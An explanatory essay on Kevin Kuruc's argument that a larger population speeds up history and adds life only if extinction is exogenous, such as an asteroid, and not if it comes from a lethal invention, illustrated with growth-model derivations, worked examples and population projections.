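# Exogenous and technology-caused extinction, and the value of a larger population

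## What are the two kinds of extinction, and why does population matter?

Economists and philosophers who study human extinction sort its causes into two kinds. Exogenous extinction happens at a date that does not depend on how fast people are born or discoveries are made. The usual example is the impact of a large asteroid. Endogenous extinction comes from human activity, such as building a new weapon or a machine that its makers cannot control, and it happens sooner when that activity speeds up. The distinction matters for the older question of whether it is good for the world to have more people, because a larger population has quite different effects under the two kinds of extinction.

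The economist Kevin Kuruc (2023), in *Population Flows and the Speed of History*, illustrated the difference with two worlds that have constant populations of 100 and 500 people. In the first case, an asteroid kills everyone in year 500. By then the smaller world has had 50,000 years of human life and the larger one 250,000. In the second case, there is no asteroid, but a technology ends humanity soon after someone discovers it, and discovering it takes 100,000 years of human life and work. The smaller world discovers it in 1,000 years and the larger one in 200, so both have had the same 100,000 years of human life when they go extinct.

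If an asteroid ends humanity, a larger population means more life before then, and more discoveries, since people make them. If an invention ends humanity, a larger population means the same amount of life in less time, because a world with a fifth as many people lasts five times as long.

### Counting lives and counting risk

The arithmetic depends on distinguishing population size from total lives, which people mix up in everyday talk about population. Population size is the number of people alive at a given time, about 8.2 billion in 2024. Total lives, written I, is all the life humanity ever lives, from the first person to the last, measured in person-years. A person-year is one person living for one year. Ten billion people living for two years make 20 billion person-years, and so do five billion people living for four. Counting in person-years avoids some of the difficulty of counting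 lives that differ in length or that an extinction cuts short.

The date of a real danger is rarely known in advance, so economists work with a hazard, which is the probability of extinction per unit of exposure. The unit differs between the two kinds of extinction. An exogenous hazard, x, is measured per year, because the chance of an asteroid this year is the same whether one billion people live on the planet or ten billion. An endogenous hazard, h, is measured per person-year, because each year of somebody's life carries some small chance of producing a discovery or an act that causes extinction. If h were one in ten trillion, a value invented for illustration, eight billion people would run a risk of 0.08 percent each year, and four billion would run a risk of 0.04 percent. The smaller population is safer in any one year, but it takes twice as many years to live the same number of person-years,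 so its total risk over that time is the same.

Risks also differ in how they unfold over time. State risk accumulates for as long as humanity stays in a dangerous condition, such as having no defence against asteroids or keeping large nuclear arsenals on alert. Transition risk comes once, when humanity goes through a dangerous change such as the first use of a lethal invention, however fast the change happens. Faster discovery can shorten the time humanity spends in a dangerous state if a later discovery ends the danger, but it only makes a transition risk come sooner.

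The nuclear example is also a reason not to treat "exogenous" as a synonym for "natural". People built the arsenals, but once the arsenals exist, the chance of a war that kills everyone may grow more with time than with the number of people alive. To that extent, the risk is exogenous, like the risk of an asteroid impact.

### More people, more ideas

Kuruc's argument challenges reasoning that has been central to the economics of growth since 1990. That reasoning starts from the fact that ideas are non-rival, which means that one person can use an idea without leaving less of it for others. The economists Geruso and Spears point out that two people who swap an apple for an orange end up with one piece of fruit each, whereas two people who swap ideas end up with two ideas each. A country that doubles its population needs twice as many apples but doesn't have to discover germ theory again.

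Paul Romer built this property into a theory of growth in 1990, and in 1995 Charles Jones gave the theory a form that economists still use. In these models, people produce ideas, and ideas raise the productivity level A, the technology available at a given time (economists call it total factor productivity). A higher A raises incomes. Since everyone can use every idea, a population that produces more of them is richer per head as well as in total. Kuruc (2024) recounts in *Population, Ideas, and the Speed of History* that several economists tried in the late 1990s to build models without this advantage of size, but Jones showed in 1999 that a larger population was still richer per head at any given time in their models. In 2022 Jones found that if a population keeps shrinking, growth in living standards eventually stops.

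Edmund Phelps expressed the underlying idea in 1968. He imagined rerunning the history of the world with only a random half of the population in every year, and said he would not do it "for the fear of losing Mozart in the process".

Kuruc replies that halving the population would delay Mozart rather than lose him. Suppose every birth has the same small chance of producing someone with Mozart's gifts. Halving the population then doubles the expected wait, but it also halves the number of people who live through each year of the wait, so the two effects cancel. For example, suppose the chance is one in ten billion. The average wait is then 100 years with 100 million births a year, and 200 years with 50 million. In both cases, about ten billion people are born before Mozart.

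Phelps is right that, on any given date, the half-sized history is more likely to be still without its Mozart, and that people alive on that date are worse off for it. Kuruc instead compares people by the order in which they are born, and on that comparison the larger population has no advantage. The twenty-billionth person can expect the same music in either history, but hears it later in the smaller one. The same reasoning applies to a cure for cancer or any other discovery, as long as discoveries come in proportion to the number of people, as the formal model assumes. In the 2023 talk, Kuruc gave the example of raising the population in the year 1300 to speed up progress. Relatively more people would then have had to live in 1300, and Kuruc found "something perverse" in putting people into a technologically immature age for the sake of speed.

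How history ends is decisive for the value of a larger population, but the exchange over Mozart leaves it out. If an asteroid ends both histories on the same day, the one with half the population has had half as many chances at a Mozart and may never get one. If both end through a lethal invention that takes a fixed amount of human effort to develop, they have had the same number of chances. Kuruc (2024), in *Population Growth, Ideas and the Speed of History*, compares a larger population to a faster conveyor belt and argues that nobody can judge the effect of the extra speed without knowing "what's at the end".

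### Where the argument came from

The argument first appears in the December 2023 slides for that talk. Kuruc was then at the Population Wellbeing Initiative, a research group at the University of Texas at Austin, and was also affiliated with the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford. He was responding to people who regard population decline as a global priority. Jones had warned of stagnation. The philosopher William MacAskill worried that a stagnating world would spend a long time exposed to a high risk of extinction. Geruso and Spears worried that humanity might become small enough to be vulnerable, or might produce little of value. Kuruc claimed that thinking of population as the speed of history "neutralizes the stagnation concern" and weakens the case for larger populations on the totalist view, which holds that a world is better the more wellbeing it contains in total. In the slides,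 he presents the result as a special case of work by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord on the value of advancing progress.

Kuruc was less sure where to draw the line between exogenous and endogenous risks, and one slide on the problem ends with "I remain confused about all of this!" A larger and more advanced civilisation might survive an asteroid that would have wiped out a smaller one, so even the standard example of an exogenous risk would depend partly on human activity.

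A full paper followed on 3 June 2024, and Kuruc presented it three days later at a National Bureau of Economic Research workshop (NBER agenda, *Fertility and Declining Population Growth in High-Income Countries*, 2024). The paper challenges the belief that everyone gains from the additional ideas of a larger population. It makes its case first with the same two-technology world as the earlier talk, then with a standard growth model.

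In the revision of 14 November 2024, Kuruc added references to Phelps and Mozart and discussed at much greater length how the cancellation might fail. For instance, larger markets might draw a bigger share of people into research, researchers alive at the same time might help one another or duplicate one another's work, or knowledge might fade over time. A new table crosses some of these possibilities with six causes of extinction, including a rogue individual, ecological collapse and a birth rate that stays too low for too long.

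Kuruc's best guess is that a larger population only speeds history up. But several of the other cases in the table favour larger populations, and on balance Kuruc concludes that having more people alive at once probably raises the expected number who will ever live. Kuruc therefore disagrees with the standard view mostly about the reason for wanting a larger population. In Kuruc's account, the reason, if there is a good one, is that more people get to exist, and the non-rivalry of ideas has very little to do with it.

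The November draft appears to be the latest version, and no journal seems to have published the paper as of December 2026. Kuruc has since moved to Middlebury College in Vermont, where he became an assistant professor of economics in 2025 (Middlebury College, *Kevin Kuruc*).

### A population close to its peak

For most of the time economists were developing these models, the question of what a smaller world population would do was hypothetical, but it no longer is. In its most recent projections, from July 2024, the United Nations (2024) expects the world's population to rise from 8.2 billion to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to about 10.2 billion by 2100. The 2100 figure is 700 million lower than the UN projected a decade earlier. ThePrint's *Global peak, ageing population & low fertility rates* reported that the UN's estimate of the chance of a peak this century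 rose from 30 percent to 80 percent over the same decade.

Some economists think that even this is too high. "Terra Incognita", which Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick released in August 2026, projects a peak of about 9 billion in 2056, roughly thirty years before the UN's date (both projections are in 红星新闻, *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年*, 2026). Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick also think 2026 may be the first year in which women worldwide are having too few children to replace their own generation, which they write "has never happened before in our history as a species" (quoted in Pethokoukis, 2026).

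Projections that stop at 2100, however, miss most of the decline. Samir KC, a demographer at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria, has extended a widely used set of scenarios to 2300. IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) summarises the results. In the central scenario, the population falls by only 2.4 percent between its peak, around 2080, and the end of the century. It then falls by another 58 percent, to about 4.2 billion in 2300. This scenario assumes that women will have 1.75 children on average in the long run. The other scenarios range from about 1 billion to more than 15 billion people, so no single figure for 2300 deserves much confidence.

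Still, KC's central scenario has the population falling to about half of today's over the next three centuries, which is roughly the change Phelps imagined making to the past. In the June paper, Kuruc describes the choice in nearly the same numbers, as one between a world that settles at 8 billion people and one that settles at 4 billion. If an asteroid is due on a fixed date, the smaller world has half as many person-years between settling at that size and the impact. If the danger is a lethal invention, the smaller world takes twice as long to reach it and, in the simplest model, loses no person-years.

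## Does a larger population give anyone better technology?

Counting person-years leaves out how good those years are, which depends partly on the technology people have. Kuruc first tests the usual view that a larger population gives people better technology. The test uses the same two worlds of 100 and 500 people, but the invention they reach after 100,000 person-years is now a helpful one. Living standards are low until then and high afterwards. The threshold could represent the person-years needed for a long series of smaller inventions that the big one requires, or the average number that pass before someone like Mozart is born.

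On a graph of living standards by calendar year, the larger world looks clearly better because it reaches a high level in year 200, while the smaller world stays poor for another 800 years.

Kuruc then redraws the graph with people, numbered in order of birth, along the bottom instead of dates. Suppose that everyone lives for exactly one year, so that each person counts as one person-year. Person 60,000 lives in year 600 of the smaller world or year 120 of the larger one, and is poor in both. Person 100,001 lives just after year 1,000 or just after year 200, and has the better technology in both. In the larger world, the discovery and the people who enjoy it both come sooner, so nobody's living standard changes.

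This comparison covers only people who live in both worlds. If one world ends before person 100,001 is born, the difference for that person is whether they live at all. Kuruc also sets aside the effect of having more contemporaries in the larger world, which could be pleasant or unpleasant but is separate from technology.

The numbering also works for the real world. Kuruc points out that about 100 billion people have lived so far. People alive today therefore have numbers around 100 billion, their grandparents have lower ones, and their grandchildren will have higher ones. If he is right, we can use a person's number to predict the technology in their lifetime, and also knowing the date wouldn't improve the prediction.

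### From dates to person-years

The example has a single discovery and a constant population. In reality, technology improves in many small steps while the population rises and falls, so Kuruc derives the same result from a standard model of growth. He starts from an equation that growth economists commonly use, among them Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*:

growth rate of A = α × (s × N)^λ × A^(−β)

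A is the productivity level, and its growth rate is its proportional increase per year. N is the population size and s is the share of people who do research, so s × N is the number of researchers. α (alpha) is how productive each researcher is, and λ (lambda) is research returns. β (beta) describes how existing knowledge affects the pace of further progress. When β is above zero, the higher productivity already is, the more slowly it grows in percentage terms.

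Kuruc simplifies the equation by holding α and s constant and multiplying them together into one number, θ (theta), which is the average contribution of one person-year to research. Most people may contribute nothing, as long as the share who do stays the same. He also sets λ to 1, so that twice as many people make twice as much progress in a year. That assumption matters a great deal, and so does the assumption that people never forget what they have discovered. The equation is now:

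growth rate of A = θ × N × A^(−β)

The growth rate of A is dA/dt, the change in A per year, divided by A. Multiplying both sides by A^β therefore gives:

A^(β−1) × dA/dt = θ × N

The left side is the rate at which A^β / β changes over time. To find the total change, add up both sides from time 0, when productivity is A₀, to some later date t:

(A(t)^β − A₀^β) / β = θ × ∫N dτ

The integral ∫N dτ is the population at every moment τ (tau) between 0 and t, added together. In other words, it is the number of person-years that humanity has lived by date t. Solving for A(t) gives:

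A(t) = (βθ∫N dτ + A₀^β)^(1/β)

Population and time now appear only inside the integral. Kuruc calls that running total i, which is also the place in history of the person-year that people are living at that moment. Writing i in place of the integral gives the main result:

A(i) = (βθi + A₀^β)^(1/β)

The result contains neither N nor t. The technology available in a person-year depends only on how many person-years came before it and on constants that don't vary with population size. This holds for any population path, including a boom or a collapse and recovery.

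Suppose that A₀ is 1, β is 2 and θ is 0.000015, values invented for illustration. Productivity is then 1.26 in person-year 20,000 and 2 in person-year 100,000, both in the world of 100 people and in the world of 500.

Economists disagree about β, but the result holds whatever its value. If β is zero, each person-year raises productivity by the same percentage, and the formula becomes A₀ × e^(θi). If β is between zero and one, the percentage gains shrink as knowledge accumulates, but the absolute gains still grow. If β is above one, even the absolute gains shrink, as they would if people made the easy discoveries first. Kuruc thinks the historical record fits a β above one best. Changing β changes the level of technology in each person-year by the same amount in both worlds. For example, if β is zero and θ is set so that productivity still doubles over the first 100,000 person-years, productivity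 in person-year 20,000 is 1.15 instead of 1.26, whether 100 or 500 people are alive.

N cancels because, in any short period, a population five times as large lives five times as many person-years and makes five times as much progress from the same starting point. Progress per person-year is therefore the same in both populations, at θ × A^(1−β), which depends on existing knowledge but not on population size. Two histories that start with the same knowledge and add the same amount with each person-year have the same knowledge at any given i.

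In the derivation, time has no effect of its own on discovery. Kuruc acknowledges that this assumption is disputable, since some experiments may take a certain number of years no matter how many people are available to run them.

*Models of the World human population growth* (2009) had already proposed measuring a community's history by the number of people who have ever lived there, which it calls the community's "internal clock". It starts from the observation that historical events come closer and closer together towards the present, much as human lives do in its model of population. It suggests that researchers could use this clock to compare isolated communities. On that view, a small island would be at an earlier stage of its history than a populous continent after the same number of centuries. The paper offers this as a conjecture, whereas Kuruc's version follows from an equation that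 economists already use for other purposes. Anyone who accepts that equation, with λ at 1, has to accept the result.

### Lives that overlap

Real people live for decades alongside billions of others, and technology improves during their lives. Each person-year in the count is therefore shared among everyone alive at the time. If ten people are alive, the first person-year takes a tenth of a year, and each of them lives a tenth of it.

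One lifetime therefore covers many person-years. During an 80-year life, a population of eight billion lives 640 billion person-years, while a population of four billion lives 320 billion. People in the larger population see twice as much research in a lifetime, which looks like a gain for all of them. Kuruc uses a second example to find the matching loss.

Suppose that 20 billion people will ever live, each for 100 years, and that some life-improving idea takes 1 trillion person-years to discover. In History A, 10 billion people live in the first century and the other 10 billion in the second. In History B, all 20 billion live at once.

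| | History A | History B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of history | 200 years | 100 years |
| Date of the discovery | year 100 | year 50 |
| Years with the idea, for each of the first 10 billion people | 0 | 50 |
| Years with the idea, for each of the other 10 billion people | 100 | 50 |
| Total person-years without the idea | 1 trillion | 1 trillion |
| Total person-years with the idea | 1 trillion | 1 trillion |

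The people who would have lived in the first century of History A are better off in History B, where they have the idea for half their lives instead of never. The other 10 billion are worse off. In History A they would have been born just as the discovery came, and had the idea all their lives. Gains and losses are both 500 billion person-years, so they cancel. (The paper's own table has 10 billion people in History B with the idea for their entire lives and none in History A. Neither figure can be right, since everyone in History B lives through the 50 years before the discovery.)

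Someone who cares about equality might still prefer History B, where everyone gets the same share of the benefit. Kuruc accepts this as a new reason to favour larger populations. But it concerns only how a fixed amount of benefit is divided, while economists who value large populations for the ideas they produce have claimed that a larger population increases that amount.

The same trade-off applies today. Kuruc remarks that people alive now might well hope for a larger next generation, because they would benefit from its discoveries later in life. Suppose eight billion people live through the 24 years to 2050, for a total of 192 billion person-years. Nine billion people would live 216 billion person-years in that time, and would have technology in 2050 that the smaller population would not reach until 2053, when it too had lived 216 billion. Anyone alive in both cases gains those three years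 of progress. The extra billion people lose if they would otherwise have lived later, with better technology. If they would otherwise never have lived, nobody loses, but then the extra lives are what the larger population has added.

### Do larger markets draw more people into research?

The derivation holds s, the share of people in research, constant. An obvious objection is that s should rise with population. If ten people have a rare disease, a company has little reason to look for a cure, but it might look for one if a thousand did.

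The model already accounts for part of this, because a population a hundred times as large has a hundred times as many researchers. The objection succeeds only if the larger population also puts a larger share of its people into research. Kuruc tests this with a small model of a market economy in which each person chooses between ordinary work, which pays a wage, and searching for a new product idea. A search succeeds with probability ω (omega), and the successful inventor sells a patent to a firm, which hires workers to make the product.

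The outcome depends on ε, which measures how readily buyers swap one product for another. If products are hard to replace, firms can charge well above their costs. In the model, a firm's profit before paying for the patent is its wage bill divided by ε − 1. New firms enter until the price of a patent equals that profit. People move between work and research until both pay the same on average, which happens when ω times the price of a patent equals the wage.

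Together these conditions imply that each product has (ε − 1)/ω workers, whatever the size of the population. A population twice as large makes twice as many products, with the same number of workers on each, and has twice as many people looking for ideas. The share of people doing research is 1/ε. If ε is 5, a fifth of the population does research whether there are a million people or ten billion. Kuruc explains that a bigger market makes patents and ordinary work more valuable to the same degree, so people have no more reason to switch to research.

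This is a good answer to the claim that market size must raise the research share, but the model covers a single period with a fixed ε, and Kuruc offers it only as grounds for a sensible baseline. It also doesn't fully answer the rare-disease example, because all its products are equally attractive to buyers and none is like a cure that only a few people need. A small population might do just as much research per person but direct it at common diseases, so people with rare diseases would lose out while others gained.

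Another version of the objection is that people do more research when they have more to build on. Rich economies may put a larger share of their people into research, and better harvests reduce malnutrition, which lets more people contribute ideas. But in both cases the share of people contributing ideas depends on productivity, and productivity still depends only on the person-years lived so far. Kuruc argues that humanity has to live the same number of person-years before harvests improve enough to raise that share, whether the population is large or small.

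The argument that technology benefits from population growth is harder to dismiss than the argument that it benefits from population size. A patent earns money for years, so it's worth more if the number of customers is growing. In Charles Jones's 1995 model, faster population growth therefore raises the share of people who work in research, but a larger population does not.

Kuruc mostly sets this aside because he wants to compare populations that have settled at different sizes. That is reasonable for the very long run, but the world may shrink for centuries before it settles, if it ever does. Suppose the decline cut the research share by a tenth. A discovery that used to take 100,000 person-years would then take about 111,000, so people would live about 11,000 more person-years without it. Their lives would be worse for it, and the cancellation would not remove that loss. But the decline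 would be the cause, and the loss would stop growing once the population became stable, whether at eight billion or at two.

### Richer at every date

This is consistent with the usual finding that a larger population is richer at any given time. With β at 2, the invented numbers from earlier give these productivity levels on three dates.

| Date | 100 people: person-years lived | 100 people: productivity | 500 people: person-years lived | 500 people: productivity |
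|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 40 | 4,000 | 1.06 | 20,000 | 1.26 |
| Year 200 | 20,000 | 1.26 | 100,000 | 2.00 |
| Year 1,000 | 100,000 | 2.00 | 500,000 | 4.00 |

The larger world is more productive at every date, and twice as productive by year 1,000. But both worlds reach a productivity of 1.26 after 20,000 person-years and 2 after 100,000.

Economists normally make the comparison by date. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (October 2026) called population growth a "fundamental driver of long-run growth" and found that, under conventional assumptions, a faster-growing population has faster long-run productivity growth. Both this and Kuruc's result can be true, because this finding is about growth per year and Kuruc's is about the technology in each person-year.

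Kuruc made the comparison by date himself five months before the talk. In *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, Eden and Kuruc (2023) asked whether the extra ideas of a larger population outweigh the disadvantage of sharing land, minerals and other natural resources among more people. In their model, people gradually lose old knowledge, so productivity eventually settles at a constant level. They use an estimate from earlier research that a 1 percent larger population has 0.2 to 0.5 percent higher productivity in the long run, which means that doubling the population would raise productivity by 15 to 41 percent. The loss from sharing resources depends on how much of the world's income goes to the owners of those resources. That share is small, and it has not risen in recent decades even though the world's population has doubled. Eden and Kuruc therefore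 conclude that the larger population ends up richer per person.

The comparison by date is the right one for questions such as how rich the world will be in 2100. It is a poor guide to whether people's lives go better over the whole of history. As Kuruc writes, "Time periods do not have incomes or experience utility, people do," but the comparison by date gives a year with 100 people the same weight as a year with 500.

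The difference is especially clear in the case that Jones warned about, a population that never stops shrinking. Suppose that a world of 10 billion people shrinks by 1 percent a year for ever. From then on, people will live a total of 1 trillion person-years (10 billion divided by 0.01). Productivity rises towards the level that corresponds to that total but never passes it. A stable population of 10 billion reaches the same level in 100 years, and its productivity keeps rising after that.

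Compared date by date, the shrinking world's technology falls further and further behind the stable world's. But if the research share is the same in both worlds, each of the shrinking world's trillion person-years has exactly the same technology as the matching person-year in the stable world. The shrinking world's progress ends because it runs out of people, and it lacks everyone who would have come after them.

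## What does a larger population gain under each ending?

If the technology in each person-year depends only on how many person-years came before it, a larger population can help only by adding person-years. If something eventually kills everyone, whether a larger population adds any person-years depends on the cause of the extinction.

### An asteroid in year 500

Suppose that the invention people reach after 100,000 person-years is the helpful one, and that an asteroid kills everyone in year 500. The world of 100 people would need 1,000 years to make the invention, so it is halfway there when the asteroid hits. The world of 500 people makes it in year 200 and has 300 years to use it. Let a person-year be worth 1 before the invention and 10 after it.

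| | 100 people | 500 people |
|---|---|---|
| Person-years before the discovery | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Person-years after the discovery | 0 | 150,000 |
| Total value | 50,000 | 1,600,000 |
| Average value of a person-year | 1 | 6.4 |

The average is more than six times as high in the larger world, but the person-years that both worlds share are no better there. These are the first 50,000 person-years, each worth 1. The whole increase comes from the 200,000 person-years that only the larger world has, which are worth 7.75 each on average. Kuruc compares this to saying that population growth in rich countries raises average wellbeing because the people it adds are better off than most. That is true, but he doubts it is what people usually mean when they aim for higher average wellbeing.

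The added person-years are the best ones because they come last. Kuruc points out that if humanity lives through 110 billion person-years instead of 100 billion, people in the final 10 billion have all the knowledge of the first 100 billion and more. Gradual progress is enough to produce this gain. In the earlier example, with β at 2, average productivity over all of history is 1.31 if history lasts 50,000 person-years and 2.11 if it lasts 250,000. The last years do have to be better than the earlier ones, which they might not be if people forgot much of what they knew.

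The 100 people could have the same history as the 500 if the asteroid came in year 2,500 instead. They would make the invention in year 1,000 and have it for 1,500 years, which is again 100,000 person-years without it and 150,000 with it. Kuruc's general rule is that, under an exogenous ending, a population that is z percent larger in every period has the same effect as delaying extinction long enough for z percent more people to live.

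The rule is about numbers of people, so it translates directly into years only if the population is constant. In that case, 10 percent more people are equivalent to 10 percent more time, so 110 people until year 500 are equivalent to 100 people until year 550. If the population is shrinking, the delay has to be longer. Suppose an asteroid hits the world of 10 billion people that shrinks by 1 percent a year, 100 years after the decline begins. Delaying the asteroid by 10 years would add less than 10 percent to the person-years lived since the decline began, because few people would be left. Adding 10 percent would take a delay of about 19 years. No delay could match a population 60 percent larger, because the shrinking world would run out of people first.

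Kuruc uses the equivalence to argue that ideas have little to do with the case for a larger population. If someone proposed to delay extinction by a century, he reasons, we would mainly ask how much it matters that more people get to live, and it would seem trivial that those people would also be richer than average. He is right that the larger world gains with or without new ideas. If nobody ever made the helpful invention, the larger world would still have 200,000 more person-years than the smaller one, each worth 1. But ideas can greatly affect the size of the gain, since with the invention the same 200,000 person-years are worth 1,550,000.

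### An invention that kills everyone

Now suppose there is no asteroid and the invention is lethal. Both worlds then end at the discovery, after 100,000 person-years, so the total value is 100,000 and the average is 1 whether 100 or 500 people are alive at a time. The two histories contain the same human lives, though the smaller world's extra 800 years might matter for other species, since Kuruc notes that nature could recover and evolution continue after a pathogen had killed only humans.

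Kuruc explains the result by saying that an extinction event is itself non-rival, because one person's discovery of a lethal technology is enough to kill everybody. A larger population makes that discovery sooner, just as it makes helpful ones sooner.

Toby Ord's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024) gives a gloomier answer for this kind of ending. Ord imagines moving every kind of progress forward by a year. If the date of extinction is exogenous, humanity skips a year at today's quality of life and gets an extra year at the final quality, which could be much higher. If extinction also comes a year sooner, humanity loses the year at today's quality and gets nothing in return. Faster progress is harmful if it brings extinction forward in this way. The same conclusion appears in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*.

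Kuruc describes his result as a special case of Ord's, yet he finds no loss. In his case, research speeds up because there are more people, and their additional lives make up for the lost years. Suppose instead that the 100 people become five times as good at research. They make the lethal invention in year 200 instead of year 1,000, after 20,000 person-years, and lose the other 80,000. A population of 500 people with ordinary abilities also makes it in year 200, but has lived the full 100,000 person-years by then.

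### Russian roulette

Nobody would know in advance which discovery was the lethal one, so it is more realistic to give every discovery a small chance of being lethal. Kuruc takes this idea from Charles Jones. *Life and Growth* (Jones 2013; final version in the *Journal of Political Economy*, Jones 2016) describes a "Russian roulette" theory of economic growth, in which nearly all new ideas raise consumption but a few cause a disaster.

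Each generation in Jones's model is a single person, who lives for one period and decides whether to do research. Research usually raises consumption by a fixed percentage, but with a small probability π (pi) it kills the person. To a close approximation, doing research is worth the risk if:

growth from research > π / (1 − π) × (value of life / consumption)

The last term is the value of being alive for one period, measured as a multiple of what the person consumes. If extra consumption loses its appeal only slowly as people get richer, the multiple stays constant, and people who find the gamble worthwhile once will always find it worthwhile. If it loses its appeal faster, the multiple rises with wealth, so people have more to lose and less to gain, and they eventually stop doing research.

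For example, suppose that research raises consumption by 50 percent with a 1 percent risk of death, and that a life is worth 4 − 1/c, where c is consumption. If c starts at 1, the first six generations choose research, but the seventh, with consumption of about 11, does not. The chance that all six avoid disaster is 94 percent.

In Kuruc's version, each new idea may end humanity, whereas in Jones's model a disaster kills only one generation and people can decide to stop inventing. If people in Kuruc's version could also stop, and their choice depended on how rich they were, the larger and smaller populations would stop after the same number of person-years. Any population that reached that point would be safe from new inventions. Something else would have to end its history, and if that was an asteroid, a larger population would gain again.

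Kuruc also attaches the risk to each idea, whereas Jones attaches it to each generation that does research. A fixed risk per generation wouldn't rise with the number of researchers, so a larger population would have more person-years before the disaster. With a fixed risk per idea, the expected number of person-years is the same whatever the population size. Suppose each idea takes 100 person-years to produce and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity. On average, history then lasts 1,000 ideas, or 100,000 person-years. The world of 100 people has one idea a year and lasts 1,000 years on average, while the world of 500 has five a year and lasts 200.

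The philosopher Nick Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn that may contain a lethal one. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3* connects this image to Jones's model, because in both the catastrophe comes as soon as someone discovers the technology, before anyone has to produce it. It isn't obvious how to count the draws. *A toy model for technological existential risk* counts them by person-years and by economic output, and gets quite different estimates of the danger. But the choice doesn't affect the comparison between populations in Kuruc's basic model. If output per person depends only on technology, both worlds have produced the same total output by person-year 50,000, so they have made the same number of draws.

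### One person in 100,000

In Kuruc's third kind of ending, the invention does no harm until somebody decides to use it. After the discovery, each person has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being both able and willing to kill everyone, for example with an engineered pathogen. If each person lives for one year, as in the toy case, another 100,000 person-years pass on average before such a person appears. Both worlds therefore have an expected total of 200,000 person-years, half before the discovery and half after. The smaller world lasts until about year 2,000 on average, and the larger one until about year 400.

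Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, models the same danger but counts years instead of person-years. In this model, E people or groups can end civilisation, and each has a probability P of doing so in any year, independently of the others. Civilisation then lasts a little less than 1 / (E × P) years on average, so its expected lifetime falls as more people gain the ability to end it.

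To estimate E for biotechnology, Sotos searched a database of medical research and found about 180,000 people who had each written at least five papers involving genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If each of them had a one in a billion chance of ending humanity in any year (a figure invented for illustration), humanity would last about 5,600 years on average, and a population of 8 billion would live about 44 trillion person-years. If both the population and the number of people able to end humanity were halved, humanity would last about 11,100 years on average and live the same 44 trillion person-years.

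The cancellation depends on E rising in proportion to population. Sotos puts E for nuclear weapons at about two, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. There would probably still be two if the world had half as many people. In that case, the expected length of history in years is the same for both populations, and the larger population gains just as it does with an asteroid.

A rogue actor is one example of a danger that comes with each person-year. Kuruc also mentions chance contact with a new pathogen and, following the philosopher Hilary Greaves, using up a resource that people need and cannot replace. A supply that is enough for 100,000 person-years lasts 1,000 years with 100 people and 200 years with 500.

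In June 2024, Kuruc considered a rogue actor the least plausible of his extinction scenarios. By November, he thought the most likely model might be either that one or a lethal invention, with new ideas arriving in proportion to population.

### An asteroid and a lethal invention

So far each world has faced only one danger. Now suppose a world faces both an asteroid due in year 500 and a lethal invention that takes 100,000 person-years to make. The asteroid kills the population of 100 after 50,000 person-years, when it is only halfway to the invention. The population of 500 makes the invention in year 200 and dies from it, after 100,000 person-years. The larger population therefore has twice as many person-years, even though its own invention kills it.

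Other population sizes follow the same rule. The total is either 500 person-years for each member of the population or 100,000, whichever is smaller.

| Population size | What ends history | Year of extinction | Total person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Asteroid | 500 | 50,000 |
| 150 | Asteroid | 500 | 75,000 |
| 200 | Both at once | 500 | 100,000 |
| 300 | Invention | 333 | 100,000 |
| 500 | Invention | 200 | 100,000 |

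Each additional person adds 500 person-years until the population reaches 200, after which additional people add nothing. Increasing the population from 100 to 500 would therefore add 50,000 person-years, all from the first 100 people added.

The date of the asteroid matters too. If it comes before year 200, it ends both histories, and the larger world has five times as many person-years. If it comes between year 200 and year 1,000, it ends only the smaller world, and the larger world's advantage shrinks as the date gets later. If it comes after year 1,000, everyone in both worlds is already dead, and population size makes no difference. Neutrality therefore requires the invention to end both histories, not just the larger one. Whatever the date of the asteroid, the larger population has at least as many person-years as the smaller one.

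The larger world gains more if the threat is a rogue actor rather than the lethal invention. The asteroid still ends the smaller world after 50,000 person-years, before anyone makes the discovery that would enable a rogue actor to end it. The larger world makes that discovery in year 200. It then has a 78 percent chance of being ended by a rogue actor before the asteroid arrives, and its expected total is about 178,000 person-years. Nobody living there could know which ending would happen, so the value of adding a person would depend on the probability of each.

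## What is an extra person worth when the ending is uncertain?

People can't know in advance whether an asteroid or one of their own inventions will end their history, so they have to value an extra person as an average over both endings. In the 2023 talk, Kuruc gives a formula for that average:

value of adding a person = p_exo × u_I

p_exo is the exogenous share, the probability that whatever finally ends humanity is exogenous. u_I is the wellbeing of the last person who ever lives. If p_exo were 30 percent, adding somebody today would be worth 30 percent of a life at the very end of history.

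The exogenous share covers the whole future, so it can be high even if the exogenous risk in any given year is tiny. If the only danger were an asteroid with a one-in-a-million chance of hitting in any year, p_exo would be 1, because an asteroid would kill everyone eventually.

### Why the last life counts

It seems odd that the added person's wellbeing doesn't appear in the formula, but an example shows why. Take the world of 500 people with the helpful invention after 100,000 person-years, an asteroid in year 500, and person-years worth 1 before the invention and 10 after it. Suppose one extra person lives there only for year 10. That year is worth 1 to the extra person. It also counts towards the 100,000 person-years, so the other 500 people get the invention a five-hundredth of a year sooner, or about 17.5 hours. In those hours they live a total of one person-year at a value of 10 instead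 of 1, a gain of 9. The extra person therefore adds 10 in all, which is the value of a person-year at the end of history.

Numbering the person-years in order gives the same answer more quickly. The first 250,000 are equally good with or without the extra person, so the only difference is the addition of a 250,001st.

Now suppose that the invention is lethal and there is no asteroid. The extra year is again worth 1 to the person who lives it. But the other 500 people each die 17.5 hours sooner, so together they lose one person-year, which is also worth 1. The extra person therefore adds no net value.

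If the world faces both dangers, an extra person-year increases the number of person-years lived before the asteroid would hit, but not the number needed to produce the lethal invention. The extra person-year therefore adds to the total only if the asteroid comes first, which has probability p_exo.

When the date of extinction is uncertain, nobody knows who the last person will be, so u_I has to be an average over the possible last people. That average should include only histories that end in exogenous extinction, because an extra person adds no value to those that end in technology-caused extinction. The formula also assumes that the extra person is typical of their time. Someone unusually happy would add the difference between their own wellbeing and that of their contemporaries, whichever kind of extinction occurs.

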